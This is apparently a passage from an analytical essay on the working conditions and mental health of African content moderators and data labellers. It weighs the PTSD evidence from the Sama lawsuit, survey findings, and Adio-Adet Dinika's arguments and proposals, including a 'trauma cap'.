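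Workers said that job adverts mentioned "customer service" or "translation", and that some of them learned what the job was only when training began. This matches the Teleperformance contract that a Swahili-speaking moderator obtained under the GDPR. One former TikTok moderator said that even the videos shown in training were not violent. By the time workers understood the job, many had already moved to another country and could not easily afford to leave.

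Foreign moderators arrived on short-term work permits, which their employers were supposed to replace with longer ones. The longer permits often did not arrive. One current TikTok moderator had been to the Kenyan immigration office several times and believed that his employer was submitting inadequate documents. He was afraid whenever he saw a police officer, because officers who stopped him asked for money. Without a valid permit, moderators could not take the annual trip home that their employers were meant to pay for. One interviewee linked a colleague's suicide to her being unable to go home, but this account is second-hand.

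NDAs and stigma made it hard for moderators to talk to family or friends about the work, and their pay was too low to afford private therapy. They therefore had to rely on counsellors who worked for the outsourcing firm. All 15 moderators found the company's wellness programme unhelpful, and they complained mainly that managers learned what they had said in confidence. One moderator calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 of the more than 200 people. Another moderator's therapist asked what the worst part of a disturbing image had been, which made the moderator picture it again. The only support offered to a former Meta moderator after she went home to South Africa was a phone number in Kenya, which she couldn't afford to call.

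Some moderators view company counselling more favourably. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 61% of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, but those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed there too. The African interviewees wanted therapists from outside the company and support that continued for six to 12 months after they left.

They also complained about how managers ran the work. One current TikTok moderator said that after finishing his queue he refreshed an empty screen to keep up his "utilisation rate", a measure of his time using the system. A former TikTok moderator said that project managers followed visiting client representatives as far as the toilet so that nobody could speak to them alone.

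The interviews show how these conditions could make the effects of the content worse, but not how much each condition contributes or how many moderators face all of them at once.

### The PTSD diagnoses in court

The best-known medical evidence comes from the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants, and a law firm filed his reports in December 2024. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Kanyanya classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe PTSD. That is about 117 people, so the Guardian's statement that more than 140 had severe PTSD, which Abdelkadir and colleagues quote, is too high.

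The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* describes the affidavit Kanyanya gave in support of the claimants. He examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating and considered many of them still to be in a precarious emotional state. Many cried during the sessions. They told him they had been expected to review graphic content for eight hours a day, sometimes ten. Neither news report names the diagnostic interview or questionnaire he used.

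A psychiatrist's examination is normally better evidence of PTSD than a questionnaire, but Kanyanya gave evidence for one side in a lawsuit, and the people he examined had volunteered and had money at stake. Each claimant wanted 50 million shillings (about $390,000) for mental distress, as part of a total claim that The Citizen puts at 25.9 billion shillings (roughly $200 million). The Associated Press reported a much larger total of $1.6 billion. None of this means that the claimants exaggerated. Even if none of the 41 unassessed claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%.

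The diagnoses cannot support the broader claim by Foxglove, a British non-profit that backs the case, that moderating Facebook causes lifelong PTSD in "almost everyone" who does it. People who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it. The lawsuit and the 2026 survey both drew on Sama's former moderators, so some people may have taken part in both, and the two sets of results may not be independent.

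Meta declined to comment on the medical reports. It again pointed to its tools for obscuring graphic content, Stockwell reported. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir that a similar feature, which greyed out parts of an image, made moderators miss violations and lowered their accuracy. One of Sama's moderators had described the same problem to TIME.

### Probable PTSD in other countries

In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues found a much lower rate of PTSD. They surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 19 in the Seattle area. In each group, about 26% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, and more than 40% scored above the cut-off for depression. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

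The Seattle participants also had clinical interviews. Five of the 19 moderators had passed the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but only one met the criteria for current PTSD in the interview. Nineteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference is a good reason not to read "probable PTSD" as a diagnosis. The interviews also identified a current mood disorder in three of the moderators, compared with none of the 26 data labellers and technical support workers in the comparison group.

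The Kenyan moderators may really have had more PTSD than the international moderators. The standard American diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure to traumatic material on a screen as a possible cause when it is part of someone's job. The Kenyan claimants reported eight hours of such exposure a day, while the international moderators averaged three hours a day of distressing content. Some of Sama's moderators, including Abrha, had also fled a war and then had to watch footage of it, so they could have been traumatised before they started the job. Nobody seems to have assessed them before then. The 81% and 26% figures therefore come from very different groups, measured in different ways, and neither is an estimate for African moderators in general.

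Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between hours of exposure and the severity of symptoms. Most of their participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, so exposure varied little, which may explain the apparent conflict with the other two surveys. Moderators who thought worse of their workplace culture did have more symptoms of depression, which fits the African interviews.

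### Pay, insecurity and automated scoring

Two surveys from June 2026 cover the working conditions of Kenyan data workers, some of whom label data and may never have moderated content. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 people surveyed by WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main employer or platform, and men 26,107 shillings (about $200).

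After adjustment for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men and none of the women reached what WageIndicator calls a Living Tariff, which covers living costs and work expenses such as internet and electricity. The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

Six in ten respondents found their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about their future. These percentages are rough, because they come from 57 volunteers and the survey took place while Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people. Still, they suggest that financial insecurity strains people who have jobs as well as those who have lost them.

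AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) focuses on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and score work. It draws on direct outreach and a confidential survey sent through Telegram and WhatsApp groups, but does not give the number of replies. Workers said employers tracked their tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time, and used the scores to decide shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Some described months "on the bench" without pay, which Sama's labellers had also described to the Fairwork researchers in 2023.

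One moderator from Tigray had to judge posts about the war there, many of them ambiguous, and said this hurt his performance scores and bonuses. His account is evidence that scoring can penalise people for difficult cases, but AlgorithmWatch did not measure distress, so the account does not show how much this affects their mental health.

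## How Dinika explains these conditions, and the objections

Dinika's fullest theoretical account of digital work comes from research outside Kenya. *Trapped in the Matrix* (Dinika 2024) draws on interviews with 41 people who mostly found work through digital platforms: 20 in Rwanda, 12 in Zimbabwe and nine in South Africa. He interviewed them in 2021, two years before he joined DAIR. Twelve drove for ride-hailing apps, 15 were online freelancers such as programmers, eight did microtasks (small online jobs) and six delivered food or goods.

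Dinika starts from what the researchers Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta call "subordinated agency". A platform lets workers choose their hours and often their clients, but it sets the fees, exposes workers to competition from around the world and gives them few ways to object. He calls the resulting loss of control "dispossession" and describes three forms of it.

Financial dispossession is the loss of control over earnings. A South African driver said Bolt, a ride-hailing company, took 30% of his earnings and would not negotiate. Task dispossession is the loss of control over how to do the work. A delivery driver in Rwanda had to follow the app's routes despite knowing the local roads and traffic better than the app did.

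Behavioural dispossession is the platform's power over conduct outside the core task. A Bolt driver in Zimbabwe said that drivers who refused distant pick-ups, which involved an unpaid journey to the passenger, saw their ratings fall and could be banned. When they complained, Bolt told them the system was automatic. Accepting pick-ups is arguably still part of the core task. A transcriber in Kigali gave a clearer example. A human manager might have allowed a day off for a neighbour's funeral, but the transcriber had no way to explain the absence to the platform, and a missed deadline could mean a bad rating.

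Dinika explains these conditions using the ideas of Marx and Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president. He takes from Marx the idea that companies treat labour as a commodity and profit by controlling how people work. Nkrumah argued in 1965 that a country could be independent in name while outsiders still ran its economy. Dinika sees a similar pattern in platforms that are headquartered abroad, design their software there, and set terms for African workers while taking a share of those workers' earnings.

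The interviews support the claim about control fairly well. They are weaker evidence of extraction, because drivers can say what commission Bolt takes but not how much of it leaves the country. The workers also had some room to resist. Drivers in South Africa switched between apps to get the best fares, and motorcycle taxi drivers in Rwanda refused passengers in protest at digital meters.

The paper is careless in places when describing its interviewees. Participant 41 is a driver studying accountancy in one passage and a social media manager in another, while Participant 27 appears as a microtask worker, a freelancer and a driver. Some people may have had several jobs, but the labels make it hard to tell how many workers are quoted. Dinika acknowledges that he would need a larger sample to generalise.

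### Applying the theory to Sama

The paper lists no content moderators among its 41 interviewees, but one worked for Zimworx, an outsourcing firm in Zimbabwe. That person complained that constant night shifts were beneath a graduate and damaged his or her social standing. The grievance is real but has little to do with control by software.

The theory fits Sama best on tasks and behaviour. Moderators worked against a time target on material they had not chosen, and supervisors watched their faces and timed their toilet breaks. This is more direct control over behaviour than anything the drivers described. Financial dispossession fits less well, because Sama's staff had salaries and mainly lost pay for overtime and for time spent waiting between projects. The gap between what OpenAI paid Sama and what the labellers earned looks a bit like a commission, although it was not all profit.

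The other big difference is that moderators had one employer and human managers. They couldn't switch to a rival app, and the foreigners among them relied on the employer for a work permit. But they shared an office where they could organise a petition, and they could sue their employer. The 2024 paper is therefore useful for describing control at Sama, but it isn't evidence of what happened there. Its findings on ride-hailing may well hold in Kenya, since Dinika told Heavybit about a Kenyan Bolt driver whose account of forced pick-ups and bans closely matched the Zimbabwean one.

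### Exploitation as a feature of the industry

In the Noema essay, Dinika calls the exploitation of data workers "a systemic feature of the industry". He argues, roughly, that the cause is more likely to be the way the industry hires than one bad employer. More than 20 workers in Kenya told him similar stories, and the Data Workers' Inquiry heard of similar problems in Germany, Venezuela, Colombia, Syria and Lebanon. The laws and employers differ, but in his account the workers tend to have few alternatives, because they are refugees, have visas tied to their jobs or live in a failing economy.

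Dinika is probably right if "systemic" means widespread. His own project recruits workers with experience of organising, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, interviewed Posada, a Yale academic who studied Venezuelans doing data work during their country's economic collapse and argues that the platforms profited from it. Rich countries have some of the same problems. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, unpaid training and unclear evaluation among American data workers, although a union has an obvious interest in the subject. These workers also valued the flexibility.

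"Systemic" could also mean that the industry can't function without exploitation. This is harder to support because it would require evidence that clients abandon any firm that treats its workers better, and Sama was able to raise moderators' pay after TIME's investigation and labellers' pay after Fairwork's visit.

Outsourcing firms reply that they pay more than the local alternatives, the core of the impact-sourcing defence. Dinika answered a version of this argument in the Heavybit interview. A colleague had told him about a company, which he did not name, that employed refugees and said they were better off than the average person in their country. Dinika accepted that $3 was better than $2, but said that paying someone $3 while everyone else gets $2 is no favour when the minimum wage in the United States or Germany is $12. The US federal minimum was $7.25, though many states set higher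 ones.

The company compares the job with the worker's other options, while Dinika compares the pay with what the same work would cost in a rich country. Both can be right, because a deal can leave someone better off and still be unfair. Dinika's comparison is not very strong by itself, since living costs differ and he accepts that pay will too. The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama is a better benchmark, because it shows what a client would pay for an hour of this work in Nairobi.

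The company's comparison leaves out the harm, and a moderator who earns an extra dollar an hour but develops PTSD may well be worse off. The defence also assumes that people knew what they were accepting, but several moderators learned what the job was only after they had moved to Kenya.

A job can also be better than the local alternatives and still be bad. Experienced workers told Fairwork's researchers that Sama was one of the better employers. But in *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, published by In These Times, a member of the Fairwork project called conditions at an annotation company in Kenya and Uganda, presumably Sama, "akin to a digital sweatshop".

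Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute in an interview that technology companies call data work entry-level or temporary and assume that this excuses the conditions. She says politicians who want foreign investment often support them. The excuse would be stronger if the jobs led to better ones, but when Sama promoted Kings, the labeller from Kibera, it made him a content moderator.

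### Liability and the move to Ghana

Dinika argues that outsourcing lets the client benefit from the work while a contractor is held responsible for the conditions. Non-disclosure agreements keep the public from hearing about any harm, and a worker on a short contract has little chance of redress. He concludes that regulation should hold the technology companies responsible too.

The record on Meta and OpenAI supports most of these steps, but it doesn't show that either company outsourced to avoid responsibility. Companies have ordinary reasons to outsource, and Dinika notes that moderating less widely used languages typically means recruiting people from the countries where those languages are spoken. His argument depends only on the effect of outsourcing, whatever the motive. In Kenya the effect so far has been delay. The courts have let the moderators pursue Meta, but more than two years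 passed between Motaung's suit and the appeal ruling.

The main objection is that a country that makes clients liable will lose the jobs, and Meta's departure from Kenya is the obvious test. Foxglove (2025), which backs the moderators, says that Meta left instead of obeying the court order that had suspended the redundancies. In 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian traced the work to an office in Accra, Ghana. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that about 150 people were moderating Facebook, Instagram and Messenger there for Teleperformance. Meta had kept the location secret and refused for months to name the contractor.

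So Kenya lost the work, and the timing fits the objection. The lawsuits are a plausible main reason for Meta's departure, but the timing alone can't prove that they were.

Meta's contractor still faced legal trouble after the move. Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators* reported that lawyers were preparing to sue the contractor in Ghana, where moderators described depression, anxiety, insomnia and substance abuse. The moderators also said that the counsellors were not doctors and that health information staff had given the company reached managers. Teleperformance disputed this and said it hired licensed professionals, according to People of Color in Tech (2025).

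The investigation reported that conditions in Accra were worse than in Kenya in almost every way. If so, the jobs Kenya lost were replaced by worse ones in Ghana, which is a problem for efforts to improve conditions one country at a time and a reason to have similar rules across the continent. Dinika suggests that the African Union and the African Continental Free Trade Area could help countries agree on consistent policies. Companies could still leave Africa. The need for African languages might discourage this, but probably not by much, since Sama brought speakers to Nairobi from other countries. A liability law in the client's home country would be harder to escape, because it would apply wherever the client sent the work.

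### Hidden labour and automation

Dinika argues that talk of automation hides the people who do the work. Companies tell the public that AI keeps their platforms safe, but the software is often only a first filter and a person makes the final decision. Users who believe a machine made that decision won't ask how the person is treated. Companies then justify the harm by promising systems that need no people, although building those systems takes more human labour.

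One of his examples is Amazon's supposedly automated shops. The Information, a technology news site, reported that around 1,000 workers, mostly in India, tracked customers and recorded their purchases by hand. Amazon agreed that it had hired people to check videos but denied the number and that they watched shoppers live. The dispute weakens the example, which also isn't about moderation. OpenAI's text detector, which depended on Sama's labellers, would have been a better example.

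In a more recent case, a person did work that was presented as AI. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography for an AI data company. He then started a second job as the person behind "AI" sex chatbots, sending messages to people he suspected were in the United States. An algorithm chose which persona he used.

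Dinika also wrote in 2024 that AI was nowhere near capable of understanding the nuances of human communication, such as sarcasm and cultural context. He cited no test results, and language models have become much better since then, so the claim needs new evidence before anyone applies it to moderation in late 2026. A useful test would compare the mistakes that current models and trained moderators make on the same difficult posts, including some in Tigrinya and Amharic. The models would not have to be perfect, since Sama required its moderators to be right only 84% of the time.

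His point about less widely used languages may hold for longer, because models have less text in those languages to learn from. But he told Heavybit that a DAIR colleague was building a translation system for Tigrinya and Amharic, and that independent checks had found it much better than Google's. Models' weaker performance in these languages therefore seems to be partly due to a lack of investment.

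Data work would continue even with better moderation software. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, describes people sorting and annotating thousands of items so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* reports that Surge AI, which sells labelled data, had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, and that investors have valued its competitor Mercor at $10 billion.

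However, some of this demand is for specialists. The Pulitzer Center describes "AI tutors" with graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature, and Hendrix writes that gig-style terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers. The demand supports Dinika's view that AI still depends on people, but it doesn't mean a moderator in Nairobi will have a job. Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant in April 2026 while the wider market was growing.

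Dinika has never ruled out that automation could displace moderators, and in the Heavybit interview he said only that it was not happening yet. Better automation would weaken his claim that moderators are indispensable, but not his claim that companies owe something to the workers whose decisions trained the software.

### From training to authority over AI

Dinika's view of who should fix these problems has changed. In a 2023 interview with African Business, he said responsibility fell mainly on African governments, which should quickly train young people for digital jobs. He praised Rwanda as a model. He also warned that, without proper labour protections, AI could lead to the exploitation of African workers, and that digital jobs had created a "reserve labour force", meaning a surplus of people competing for work.

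These two positions partly conflict. Training more people for the same jobs increases the surplus of workers and reduces each worker's bargaining power, unless the number of jobs grows as quickly.

His 2024 fellowship project, as CAIS describes it, was about job security, wages and legal protection. The Noema essay, published that September, put most of the responsibility on technology companies. His 2025–2026 project at Mila, which ZeMKI lists as *Governing AI From Below*, was about worker-centred frameworks for "global algorithmic safety and accountability". In an August 2026 interview for Rebecca Mbaya's African Innovators Series, he argued that fair pay and protection from harm are not enough, and that the people whose judgement goes into AI should have some authority over what it becomes, according to Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Adio-Adet Dinika, Ph.D, on "The African Innovators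 Series"*.

This was more a change of emphasis than a change of view. He had already interviewed the platform workers in 2021, and African Business was asking him mainly about job losses and investment. But training prepares people for jobs that companies have designed, while authority would let workers help decide what those companies build.

One defence of the claim about authority is that workers contribute their judgement, for instance when they decide whether a post is hate speech, and so deserve a say in how companies use that judgement. Unless Dinika adds something, this argument would also give a say to writers, engineers and ordinary users, since they contribute to AI too. People who help make something, such as a bridge, also don't usually get to decide who uses it.

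The other defence is that workers know where the rules fail. Moderators see the posts that fit no category and the targets that force bad decisions, so a company that ignored them would lose useful information. This is a good argument for consulting them, though not necessarily for giving them a veto. Workers can also have a stake in the decisions. Abrha, for example, had difficulty with angry posts by fellow Tigrayans, and a moderator from the other side of the war might have wanted different rules.

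A lot depends on what "authority" means in practice. Dinika is more specific about the workplace, where he wants workers to help design and oversee the software used to manage them. This proposal is easier to defend because the software affects them more than anyone else.

### His proposals

Across the 2024 paper, the Heavybit interview and the Noema essay, Dinika recommends:

- clear rules on the length of contracts and on pay, including minimum wages and social protection for gig workers;
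- collective bargaining rights and support for unions;
- transparency about how software sets pay, assigns tasks and scores performance, with a right to contest its decisions;
- workers' access to the data that companies hold about them, and the power to delete it;
- regular counselling from therapists trained in this kind of trauma, in workers' own languages, continuing after the job ends;
- a "trauma cap" on the amount and type of disturbing content a person can see in a given period;
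- an independent body, including former data workers, that could make unannounced inspections and impose penalties.

He also wants the public to put pressure on companies, through boycotts if necessary.

The trauma cap is the most original of these. Dinika compares it to radiation limits for nuclear workers. A video of extreme violence would use up more of a worker's allowance than a spam post, and workers would get breaks, rotation to milder material and annual "trauma leave". But there is no agreed unit of trauma, and surveys of moderators have given mixed results on how closely symptoms follow exposure, so any precise limit would be partly guesswork at first.

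A cap would also spread the exposure across more people. If it halved what each moderator could see and the amount of content stayed the same, a company would need twice as many moderators. This could still be worthwhile if the worst harm comes from heavy exposure. Workers might also lose money, as OpenAI's labellers did when they lost their bonus for explicit content. Rotation and breaks would be easier to introduce, and a company could start them without setting an exact limit.

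The inspection body would need legal power over both an office in Nairobi and a client in California, and Dinika does not explain which government or treaty would provide it.

Unions require fewer new institutions, but forming one has been difficult. An official at Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organisation, told Dinika that when data workers tried to set up their own union, they were told to join the one for postal and telecommunications workers. Richard Mathenge, a former team lead who helps run the African Content Moderators Union, believes he lost his job because of his organising. Dinika also heard rumours that senior officials wanted bribes to register the union, but he names no source.
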